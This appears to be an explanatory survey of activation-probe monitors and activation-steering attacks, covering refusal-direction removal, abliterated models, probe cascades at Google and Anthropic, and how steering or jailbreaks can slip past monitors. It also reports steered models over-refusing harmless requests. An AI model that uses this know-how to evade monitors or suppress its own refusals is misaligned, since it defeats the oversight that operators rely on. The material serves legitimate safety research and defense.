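# Activation monitors and activation-steering attacks: what tests of one against the other show

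## Reading and changing a model's internal activations

Activation monitoring and activation steering both work on activations, the numbers a large language model computes internally while it processes text. An activation monitor raises an alarm when these numbers indicate a harmful request or reply. Activation steering changes the numbers while the model runs, which changes what the model writes. The two techniques share most of their mathematics. They also come into conflict, because steering can stop a model from refusing harmful requests, and a developer may rely on a monitor to catch the requests that the model fails to refuse.

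### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. To write a reply, it adds one token, runs again on the longer text, and repeats. Most language models are transformers, which do this computation through a stack of layers.

For every token, the model begins with a vector (a list of numbers) that it looks up in a table. Each layer computes a further vector and adds it to the one already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream: at any depth it is the sum of the starting vector and the output of every layer so far. A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information from one token's residual stream to another's, and the feed-forward part works on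 each token separately. If x is the residual stream where a layer begins, the layer performs two additions, which the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) sets out in essentially this form:

x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

An activation is the vector at one layer for one token. Gemma 2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers and 2,304 numbers per activation (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026, *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*). A 20-token prompt therefore produces 520 activations, or about 1.2 million numbers. In large models, a single activation can have tens of thousands of numbers.

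Each layer adds to a running total, and what it adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so information about a request can remain available to a monitor through much of the model. Later layers take their input from the same total, so steering at layer 10 changes the input to every layer after it. Because attention moves information between tokens, the activation at the last token of a request can carry information about the whole request.

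### From averages to a direction

Researchers widely assume that models represent many concepts as directions in activation space. A direction is a vector of length 1 along which some property, such as harmfulness, varies. The simplest way to find one is to run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, recording the activation at the same layer and token position each time. Subtracting the average harmless activation from the average harmful one, then dividing the result by its length, gives the direction.

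Subtraction removes what the two sets have in common and keeps every difference between them, including accidental ones. For this reason, Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, stripped the closing punctuation from every prompt. The harmful prompts in one widely used collection all end in a full stop and the harmless prompts typically do not, so a classifier could separate the two sets almost perfectly by punctuation alone.

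Imagine a toy model whose activations have only two numbers, with four prompts to learn from:

| Prompt | Activation | Score along the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless A | (0, 2) | 1.6 |
| Harmless B | (2, 0) | 1.2 |
| Harmful C | (3, 6) | 6.6 |
| Harmful D | (5, 4) | 6.2 |

The harmless average is (1, 1) and the harmful average is (4, 5). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8). Papers tend to call it w when they read along it, v when they add it and r when they remove it. In this example all three are the same vector.

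Multiplying an activation h by the direction w entry by entry and summing the products gives its score, h·w. A new request with activation (5, 2.5) scores 5 × 0.6 + 2.5 × 0.8 = 5. Harmless requests score 1.4 on average and harmful ones score 6.4, so a threshold halfway between, at 3.9, would flag the new request. A small classifier like this, trained on activations, is called a probe, and most activation monitors contain at least one.

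Adding a multiple of the direction v changes the activation h to h' = h + αv, where α sets the strength. For example, harmless prompt B has the activation (2, 0). Adding the direction with α = 5 gives (5, 4), which is the activation of harmful prompt D. From that point on, the toy model computes as if it had received D.

Removal subtracts the activation's component along the direction, giving h' = h − (h·r)r. The request at (5, 2.5) has a component of 5, so removal leaves (5, 2.5) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2, −1.5), and the new score is zero. For this request, addition with α = −5 gives the same result, but removal adjusts its strength to each activation, so every score ends at zero however high it started.

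A monitor that read the request before the removal would have scored it 5 and raised an alarm, but one that read it afterwards along the same direction would get 0 and raise no alarm. Reading along another direction would not help in two dimensions, because the only perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6), gives A and C the same score and B and D the same score, and so carries no information about harm. A real model has thousands of dimensions, and only experiments can show whether the remaining ones still carry information about harm.

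If a probe reads along w and an attacker removes r, the probe's score changes from h·w to h·w − (h·r)(r·w), where r·w is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The probe loses its whole score if it reads along r, and none of it if w is perpendicular to r. Llorente-Saguer measured the angle between two harm directions in four instruction-tuned models, one derived from activations across all the prompt's tokens and the other from the last token only. They were about 73° apart on average. The cosine of 73° is 0.29, so removing one direction would change the score of a probe along the other by 0.29 times the component removed. This is a rough guide at best, because later layers compute from the altered activations, and because Llorente-Saguer's first direction is used to score the largest values over many tokens rather than a single activation.

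Flat drawings are also a poor guide to angles in high-dimensional spaces. Galeone and colleagues point out that in 2,304 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so they are almost perpendicular by chance.

### Representation engineering

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) proposed a single approach to reading and changing activations. For reading, they showed a model texts that varied in some concept, recorded the activations, extracted a direction (typically from 5 to 128 examples) and scored new texts by the dot product of their activations with that direction. For control, they added the direction, subtracted it or projected it out, as in the toy example. They applied this approach to honesty, power-seeking and emotion, among other things. Steering LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, towards happiness raised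 its compliance with harmful instructions from 0% to 100%.

They also warned that a direction that detects a concept well may control it poorly, and later work supports the warning. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared several ways of fitting a direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. For deception and high-stakes situations, logistic regression (a standard method of fitting a classifier) gave the best detector on unfamiliar data, while the plain difference of averages steered best. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistake, the reverse was true. Detection of high-stakes situations worked best at layer 20, while steering worked best at layers 6 to 10. Steering mainly changed the model's yes-or-no judgement of a transcript, and the replies it wrote barely changed in most of the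 tests.

In a company preprint, Galeone and colleagues found a single direction that both distinguished two ways of presenting data and, when added, switched the model from one to the other. They found no such shared direction for invented facts. A probe perfectly distinguished questions about real entities from questions about made-up ones, but the detection direction they compared was about 83° from the direction that made the model decline to answer. They caution that the angle does not predict how steerable a behaviour is. The best directions for an attacker and a defender may therefore be different vectors at different layers, in which case an attack along one need not disable a monitor that reads the other.

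### Safety training, refusal and jailbreaks

A model trained only to predict text will continue a harmful request as readily as any other. Developers therefore train it further, on examples of good answers or on comparisons between better and worse ones, until it follows ordinary instructions and declines dangerous ones. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) describes a simple dataset that pairs each harmful prompt with one of 20 stock refusals, such as "I can't assist with that", and includes two harmless prompts for every harmful one. Without harmless examples, a model can learn to refuse too much.

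A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would normally refuse. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes jailbreaks as surface changes that keep the harmful intent but shift the model away from refusal, such as framing the request as role-play or a hypothetical. Some papers also use the word for changes made inside the model. Unlike an input jailbreak, steering can leave the request unchanged.

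### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied the method of averages to refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute a candidate direction at every layer for each formatting token after the user's request. They then tested the candidates on separate prompts and chose the one that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, with little other change in behaviour.

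The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. When Arditi and colleagues removed the chosen direction at every layer and token, the models refused less often and gave harmful answers. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide the physical benefits of yoga because yoga might be dangerous. They also showed that editing a model's weights can make the removal permanent, and people now call models edited this way "abliterated".

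The "refusal direction" is named for its effect on the model's behavior. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might represent something like "harm" or "danger". Their method leaves this open because it contrasts harmful prompts with harmless ones to produce candidate vectors, and uses refusal only to make the final choice among them. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead contrasts prompts that a model refused with prompts it did not refuse, then uses the same formulas to add or remove the resulting vector.

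Later studies suggest that the single refusal direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, from policy violations to requests beyond the model's abilities, and finds a distinct direction for each. Steering along any of them, however, produces much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work that found families of directions that can control refusal, and other work that separated the model's representation of harm from its refusal.

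Still, the basic effect has held up on newer models. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) used steering both to induce and to suppress refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, and traced most of the effect to roughly a tenth of the connections between the models' components. These are small open models, and Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their own finding may not extend to the largest proprietary ones.

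### Two separate targets

An attacker who can alter a model's activations may also be able to mislead a detector that reads them. The toy example suggests that this depends on which layer the detector reads and along which direction. Cheng and colleagues add vectors at one layer, so the activations at earlier layers are the same as in an unsteered run on the same text, and a monitor reading those layers would be unaffected. Arditi and colleagues remove a direction at every layer, so a monitor could rely only on information outside that direction.

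An attack that stops a model from refusing may still set off a monitor's alarm, because the alarm comes from a separate system. The operator can use that system to block the reply or call in a human reviewer. Zou and colleagues reported an early case that involved jailbreaks instead of steering. They used 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions to fit a harmfulness reading in Vicuna-13B, an open chat model. A hand-written jailbreak lowered the model's refusals of harmful instructions from 99% to 65%, and an automatically generated one lowered them to 16%. The reading still distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 90% accuracy.

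Arditi and colleagues got a different result in Qwen 1.8B Chat, where a generated string of text that defeated refusal also lowered activations along the refusal direction to roughly the level of harmless requests. A monitor reading that direction would have missed the attack. They tested one string on one model, which was not the model Zou and colleagues used, so both results can be true. Still, the two results are a reason to check whether any given monitor detects harm itself or only the model's inclination to refuse.

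Neither of those attacks was designed to evade a monitor. An adaptive attacker, who knows about the monitor, has to get the harmful reply without triggering it, and a change that helps with one of these goals may hinder the other. Arditi and colleagues chose their direction only for its effect on the model's behaviour, so if a monitor still works after that direction is removed, this doesn't show that it would withstand an adaptive attacker.

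## How an activation monitor turns activations into an alarm

The toy request in the previous section had a single activation, so one multiplication could score it. A real request has an activation for every token at every layer, and the model computes more as it replies. The monitor's builder therefore has to decide which activations to read, how to combine them into one score, where to set the threshold, and what to do with a request whose score crosses it.

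### Which layer and which token

Suppose a user sends a 20-token request to Llama-3.3-70B, an open 80-layer model from Meta. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, would read only the 20 activations at layer 31. They chose that layer by comparing probes on examples held out from training. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, also read one layer, halfway through Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

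In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) join a token's activations from every layer into one long vector, [h₁; h₂; …; h_L], and train a single linear probe on it. The probe got worse whenever they gave it fewer layers. But using every layer makes training more awkward. Kramár and colleagues save one layer's activations to disk and reuse them for each new probe, and the storage this needs grows with the number of layers.

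The choice of token also matters. Chat software wraps each request in a template, which adds a few special tokens between the user's last word and the start of the reply. The last token of the instruction and the last template token before the reply are both natural places for a monitor to read activations. Attention lets both carry information about the whole request.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied three open chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that the two positions mainly carry different information. Without the template tokens after the request, Llama 3 8B refused 59% of harmful instructions instead of 96%, which suggests that much of the refusal forms at those tokens. The researchers then examined harmful requests that the models had answered and harmless ones they had refused. At the last instruction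 token, the activations for these requests mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the last template token, they grouped by whether the model refused, although in Llama 2 this pattern appeared only in the later layers.

A monitor that reads either position can stop a request before the model starts to reply, but it cannot detect harm that emerges only in the reply. To detect that harm, a monitor has to keep reading activations during generation and update its score with each new token, as the Anthropic probe does.

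### From many activations to one score

A linear probe gives token j the score s_j = w·h_j + b, where h_j is the token's activation and b is a constant. The function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^−s) converts the score to a number between 0 and 1. For example, a score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a score of 3 becomes about 0.95. The toy example computed w by subtracting one average from another, but the probes in this section learn w and b from labelled examples, through a training procedure that penalises confident mistakes.

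The monitor then has to pool the token scores. The table applies six pooling rules to two invented requests of six tokens each. One request has a single stray high score, and the other has three moderately high scores in a row.

| Pooling rule | Calculation | Scores 0, 8, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Scores 0, 0, 0, 6, 6, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Σ s_j / n | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Last token | s_n | 0 | 6.0 |
| Maximum | largest s_j | 8.0 | 6.0 |
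| Softmax | Σ exp(s_j) s_j / Σ exp(s_j) | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Rolling window | largest mean of 3 neighbouring scores | 2.7 | 6.0 |
| Moving average | largest e_j, where e_j = 0.5 s_j + 0.5 e_(j−1) | 4.0 | 5.3 |

The maximum and softmax rules rank the stray token above the sustained run, and the other four rank the run higher. The right ranking depends on what the monitor is meant to detect.

An attention probe learns which tokens to count. It has two learned vectors, a query q that sets each token's weight and a value v that sets its score:

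score = Σ exp(q·h_j)(v·h_j) / Σ exp(q·h_j)

Unlike the attention inside a transformer, this calculation takes little compute even on long texts. Each new token adds one term to each of the two sums, so the monitor only has to store the running totals.

McKenzie and colleagues compared attention, softmax, mean, maximum, last-token and rolling-window probes. The first three did best, and the last-token probe did consistently badly, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on context spread throughout it. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at a single token can encode harmfulness. The two results may be compatible, because Zhao and colleagues tested individual instructions, while McKenzie and colleagues included long dialogues and medical transcripts.

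A probe can also be a small neural network. Kramár and colleagues pass each activation h through two layers 100 units wide, y = A₁·ReLU(A₂·h), and then pool the results. A₁ and A₂ are learned matrices, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Unlike a linear probe, whose boundary is flat, this probe can learn a curved boundary between harmful and harmless activations.

Another approach needs no harmful examples at all. The designer records the average μ and the covariance Σ of activations on ordinary requests, and the monitor measures how far a new activation lies from them:

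distance² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Dividing by the covariance makes a deviation count for more in directions where ordinary requests vary little. If we use plain distance for simplicity, the two harmless prompts in the toy model each lie 1.4 from their average, and the new request lies 4.3 from it. But an unusual but innocent request, perhaps in a rare language, may also lie far from the average. All the monitors described below learn from labelled examples of what they should catch.

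### Monitoring harmfulness or monitoring refusal

Zhao and colleagues turned their finding about reading positions into a monitor called Latent Guard. It reads the last instruction token at every layer and compares the activation's angle to two class averages, one from 100 harmful prompts and one from 100 harmless ones:

Δ_harmful = (1/L) Σ_l [cos(h_l, μ_l,harmful) − cos(h_l, μ_l,harmless)]

Here L is the number of layers. A positive result means the activation points more towards the harmful average, and Latent Guard flags the request. Zhao and colleagues set the threshold at zero because it is the natural midpoint, but acknowledge that the best value may be different.

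Latent Guard can disagree with a linear probe because cosine similarity ignores the length of an activation. In the toy model, harmful activations differ from harmless ones mainly in being longer. Harmless prompt A has a cosine of 0.78 with the harmful average and 0.71 with the harmless average, so Latent Guard would flag it, although the linear probe scored it well below the threshold. Latent Guard works on a real model only if harmful and harmless activations point in different directions. In tests described later, it was often at least as accurate as a dedicated safety classifier.

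The same formula gives a refusal monitor. Zhao and colleagues calculate Δ_refuse at the last template token, using the averages of refused and accepted prompts in place of those of harmful and harmless ones. The refusal and harmfulness scores tend to agree on requests that the model handles correctly, but they can differ on its mistakes. Many harmful requests that Llama 2 answered still had a positive harmfulness score, and harmless requests that it refused had a negative one. A refusal monitor is therefore likely to repeat the model's own errors, missing harmful requests that the model answered and flagging harmless ones that it refused.

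A probe trained on prompts labeled harmful or harmless may not learn to detect harmfulness. If the model refuses every harmful training prompt and answers every harmless one, the probe can match the labels by detecting refusal instead. To distinguish harmfulness from refusal, a designer needs examples of harmful prompts the model answered or harmless prompts it refused, activations read at a particular position, or some other evidence.

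*AlignTree* (Goren, Katz and Wolf, 2026) uses both kinds of signal. It finds a refusal direction by the method of Arditi and colleagues and measures the activation of the prompt's final token along it at every layer. It also trains support vector machines, with a kernel that allows curved boundaries, to separate harmful from harmless prompts. There is one for each of the prompt's first three and last five tokens at every layer. It keeps the most accurate of these classifiers, half as many as the model has layers. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, this means training 256 classifiers and keeping 16. Together with the 32 refusal measurements, these give 48 numbers per prompt, which a random forest of 50 small decision trees turns into one harmfulness score.

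AlignTree blocks any prompt that scores above the threshold. It reads only the prompt, although Goren and colleagues describe it as monitoring activations during generation. On Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the success rate of one set of prompt-injection attacks from 43% to 18% and of malware requests from 9% to 5%, without raising refusals on four sets of harmless questions. On the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, it lowered the success rate of the same prompt-injection attacks only from 50% to 41%. AutoDefense, in which several language-model agents discuss each case, stopped all of those attacks on both models, but Goren and colleagues report that it needs 20 extra model runs.

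Half of AlignTree's design depends on the refusal direction, so an attacker who removes that direction would disturb the inputs based on it. The support vector machines might still work because they learn from whole activations, depending on how much of what they learned was refusal itself.

### Setting the threshold and acting on an alarm

A lower threshold catches more harmful requests and raises more false alarms. Goren and colleagues chose theirs to favour precision, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. For Qwen2.5-7B, the threshold was 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1.

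The study by McKenzie and colleagues shows why a probe may be too inaccurate to block requests by itself. They trained probes to detect "high-stakes" interactions, where the model's output could have serious consequences. This category is broader than misuse and includes a patient asking for medical advice. The training data were synthetic conversations, and the tests used six collections of different material. The best probes reached an AUROC above 0.91, comparable to separate language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and used about a millionth of the computation. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, however, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%.

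If a misuse monitor with the probe's error rates screened a million requests, 100 of them harmful, it would catch 43 of the harmful ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Blocking all flagged requests would be hard to justify, but sending them to a more accurate classifier might be reasonable, since a false alarm would then only require some extra computation.

A two-stage system of this kind is a cascade. In the form that Kramár and colleagues use, the probe has two thresholds:

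- score at or below τ₁: let the request through
- score between τ₁ and τ₂: ask a language model
- score at or above τ₂: raise the alarm

McKenzie and colleagues instead send the language model the requests whose probe scores are closest to the median, then average its score with the probe's. They use the median because their probe's probabilities were systematically too low. The rule suits their test sets, which were built so that half the requests are high-stakes. In live traffic, where harmful requests are rare, the median request would be ordinary, so an operator would probably need a different cut-off.

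In this study, cascades often outperformed both the probe and the language model they combined, even when the language model was the weaker of the two. McKenzie and colleagues infer that the two make different kinds of mistakes. The probe sometimes reacted to single words. For example, it rated a harmless question about a food delivery as high-stakes because the question mentioned an emergency exit. In a summary of the work, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that 32 labelled examples from the intended setting raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and that 256 raised it above 0.97, better than any language-model monitor they had tested.

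The cascade sends a request to the second-stage language model only if the probe's score reaches a threshold. An attack that reliably keeps the score below that threshold therefore defeats the whole cascade, however good the language model is at classifying requests.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to identify because an attacker's question can closely resemble one from a security engineer or a student. The researchers applied the probes only to what the user sends and left the model's replies to future work.

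The main obstacle was the length of the prompts. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, and the long test prompts averaged more than 900,000. They were mostly computer code, with the harmful request at the beginning, at the end or just before the final block of code. If 100 harmful tokens score 10 each and all the others score −1, the mean is still about −0.999, so a probe that averages the scores would miss the attack. A probe that takes the maximum would catch it, but any one of the 900,000 tokens in a harmless prompt could then cause a false alarm. If each token had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, independently of the others, about 59% of harmless prompts this long would set off the alarm.

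The results follow this pattern. The last column gives a weighted error over nine test sets. A false alarm on an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Short attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 8.63% |
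| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 5.35% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 4.8% | 1.7% | 9.7% | 2.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 13.4% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 2.21% |

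MultiMax has several value vectors, or heads. It finds the highest token score for each head and adds these scores together: score = Σ_heads max_j (v_head·y_j), where y_j is the output of the small network for token j. The rolling-window design combines averaging with taking the maximum by computing an attention-weighted average within every stretch of 10 tokens and using the highest one. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite programs and keeps the best ones, tried about 2,500 probe designs and independently arrived at something similar to MultiMax.

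Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also solved most of the problem, but took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. Kramár and colleagues chose the rolling-window probe for further work because it came close to that result after training only on short prompts and was more consistent than some of the other probes. The linear probes may be better than their rank suggests. On a separate group of public datasets, the team's linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, while earlier researchers had reached 0.94 with logistic regression. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to training settings tuned for larger probes.

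One version of the rolling-window probe had a weighted error of 2.50%, higher than that of Flash or Pro but lower than the 3.71% of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The team nevertheless writes that this version outperforms all the language models. The ranking depends partly on how errors are weighted. When the team gave missed attacks less weight, the selected probe's error was 0.88%, against 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash.

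The probe's main advantage is therefore its cost, which was less than one ten-thousandth of a language model's. A cascade, in which the probe passes some requests to Flash, had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. For the version with the lowest error, Kramár and colleagues give the share of requests passed to Flash as 8% in one place in the paper and about 3% in another. The probes remained weak against deliberate evasion. The selected probe missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten.

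All these figures come from offline tests. As of January 2026, Google had put misuse probes into public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the deployment. They do not report the design of these probes or their error rate on live traffic.

### Anthropic's probe-first cascade

Anthropic's monitor also checks the model's replies. It is meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company previously checked requests and replies with separate language models, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers. The version that Cunningham and colleagues describe monitors Claude Sonnet 4.5 and puts a linear probe in front of such a classifier.

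A probe that runs during generation is harder to train than one applied to a finished text, because the training labels describe whole exchanges but the probe has to score each token as it arrives. Two exchanges may open with the same harmless paragraph before one gives dangerous instructions and the other discusses ordinary chemistry. Standard training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the shared opening.

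Cunningham and colleagues deal with this in two steps. They first average the probe's scores over the latest 16 tokens, so that one stray token cannot trigger an alarm. They then weight each position's training penalty by how harmful the probe currently considers it:

weight_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_k)

where z_t is the averaged score at token t and the sum runs over all positions. A position scoring 3 counts about 400 times as much as one scoring −3. The probe can therefore call the opening of a harmful exchange harmless at almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange is very costly. Removing either step made the probe worse. In use, a moving average replaces the 16-token window, so the monitor needs to remember only one number between tokens.

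They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to jailbreak the model. When every classifier was set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats, about 1.4% of attacks got past the all-layer probe. It did better than the smallest separate classifier and almost as well as a larger one built from Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more innocent scientific questions. They estimate that an all-layer probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier takes about 8 billion.

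Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than either alone. The two agreed less in how they ranked attacks than two text classifiers did, perhaps because the probe has access to information that is not apparent from the text. In the final system, the probe scores every exchange as the model writes. If its score crosses the threshold, the Haiku classifier examines the exchange and the system combines the two:

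final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the final score is too high, the system refuses. Unlike the Gemini cascade, it has no upper threshold at which the probe can trigger an alarm without the classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in shadow mode on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, so roughly one escalated exchange in 110 ended in a refusal. The system used about a fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier reading every exchange. They compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original system in 2025. Two intermediate designs without probes had slightly lower rates, 0.038% and 0.036%, so the probe reduced computation but did not lower the refusal rate further.

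Outside testers then made about 198,000 attempts to get past the final system, in an estimated 1,736 hours of work. They found one serious vulnerability, but no single method that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions. They used only prompts and could not change the model's activations directly.

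## What steering does to safety behaviour, and who is able to steer

Anthropic's outside testers could only send prompts. Someone who can change activations can weaken refusal more directly. They can also do so unintentionally. For example, an operator who steers a model towards tidier formatting can make it refuse less often without noticing. Whether a monitor helps depends partly on who is steering and who controls the monitor.

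### Why a harmless vector can weaken refusal

Suppose an operator adds a vector v with strength α to make a model's answers less formal. If r is the refusal direction, the addition changes every activation's component along r by α(v·r), which is zero only if v is exactly perpendicular to r. Computing v by subtracting averages does not ensure that. If the informal examples are also ones that the model answers more readily, v will include that difference. Steering pushes the model away from refusal if v·r is negative and toward it if v·r is positive.

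In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) measured this side effect in six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions to make vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, by contrasting activations for the answer that shows the trait with activations for the one that does not. They then steered each model while it answered 100 harmful requests, either as written or inside one of two simple jailbreak templates. Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50.

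In one example, Qwen 14B gave harmful answers to 4% of the requests without steering and to 42% when steered towards self-awareness. Adding a simple jailbreak to the steering raised the figure to 80%. The first increase was unusually large, since steering without a jailbreak template typically changed attack success by less than 15 percentage points. Increases of more than 30 points were common for some traits when a template was used.

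A trait's name is a poor guide to how steering towards it affects safety. Steering towards sycophancy generally made the models easier to attack, as one might expect. But steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights made them harder to attack, and made the Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests.

Overlap with the refusal direction predicted attack success much better. In five of the six models, the more a vector pointed against the refusal direction, the more it raised attack success, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95 for one of the jailbreak templates. The smallest model, Qwen 3B, showed no clear relationship. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to overlap. In Qwen 32B, a cosine with the refusal direction that was 0.1 lower went with about 19 extra points of attack success per unit of steering strength, compared with about 4 points in Llama 2 7B.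 But the vectors differ in length, so a unit of strength may steer one model more than another, which could account for some of this trend.

Li and colleagues removed the refusal component from steering vectors before using them, but this typically undid only 15% to 25% of the change in attack success, so overlap with the refusal direction is probably not the whole explanation. They suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, and that later layers may rebuild the removed component. Overlap could still correlate strongly with attack success if vectors that oppose the refusal direction also tend to oppose other directions that matter for safety.

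In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, two members of the team, Li and Kasneci (2026), then looked for a better direction to remove. They used an optimiser to find a unit vector d for which the corrected steering vector v − (v·d)d preserves as much refusal of harmful requests as possible. The corrected vector also had to produce nearly the same trait as the original, without making the model refuse more harmless requests. They tested the corrected vector on plain harmful requests, three jailbreak templates used in training and three automated attacks not used in training. The table gives the average attack success rate, with the worst case in brackets.

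| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed from vector | Learned direction removed from vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% (43.5%) | 35.0% (63.5%) | 33.6% (61.4%) | 15.7% (29.5%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% (20.6%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 7.5% (20.3%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% (4.7%) | 12.5% (51.2%) | 10.8% (51.4%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

The learned correction brought both Qwen models slightly or well below their unsteered rates and left Llama a little above its own. So for these vectors, most of the damage to safety could be separated from the intended effect. Li and Kasneci tested only three traits, which they chose because models respond to them most reliably.

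Random steering can also weaken refusal. *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that random changes to the activations of 12 open models made harmful answers more common. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 18% of 100 harmful requests without the changes, and between 42% and 65% with random changes at its most vulnerable layer, depending on the random draw. The paper also reports figures above 90%, but these count a request as a success if a change at any one of the model's layers worked, which gives each request many chances.

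Random directions are almost perpendicular to the refusal direction, so overlap with it is unlikely to explain much of this result. Refusal seems fragile enough that a general disturbance can break it. An operator therefore cannot show that a steering vector is safe just by checking its angle to the refusal direction.

### Who can steer, and who controls the monitor

The same change to a model's activations poses different problems depending on who makes it:

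| Person | Access to activations | Control over the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a model with open weights | Can change them freely | Can remove it |
| Operates a service and steers the model to make it more useful | Can change them freely | Runs it |
| Applies a steering vector supplied by someone else | Makes changes that the supplier designed | Can run one |
| Sends prompts to a service | Cannot change them directly | None |

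A monitor, however accurate, offers no protection against someone who runs an open model on their own computer, because they can leave the monitor out and suppress the model's refusals.

The monitor becomes relevant again if someone else runs the altered model. For example, a cloud company might host an abliterated model uploaded by a customer and run its own monitor on it. The customer has changed how the model computes its activations but doesn't control the monitor that reads them. Tests of steering against a monitor are mostly relevant to situations like this, or to the case of the operator and the borrowed vector.

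### An operator who steers for usefulness

In *Steering Externalities* (2026), Xiong, He and colleagues studied operators who steer their own models for ordinary commercial reasons. The attacker can only send prompts and cannot see or change the steering. The researchers tested Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B with two kinds of vector, both made entirely from harmless requests. The compliance vector was meant to stop the models from refusing harmless questions, and the formatting vector to make them answer in JSON, a structured text format that software can read.

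Both vectors worked as intended. The compliance vector reduced Gemma's refusal rate on harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the formatting vector raised Llama 2's share of valid JSON from 61% to 74%. But both also made the models answer more harmful requests. With the compliance vector, the share of 400 harmful requests that Llama 3 answered rose from 2% to 38.5%, without any jailbreak. With the formatting vector, Llama 2's share rose from 0% to 11.5%.

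The formatting result is more surprising than the compliance result because JSON has no obvious connection to refusal. Xiong and colleagues made the compliance vector by contrasting refusals with helpful openings, so it is close to a refusal direction with its sign reversed, even though every request in the data was harmless.

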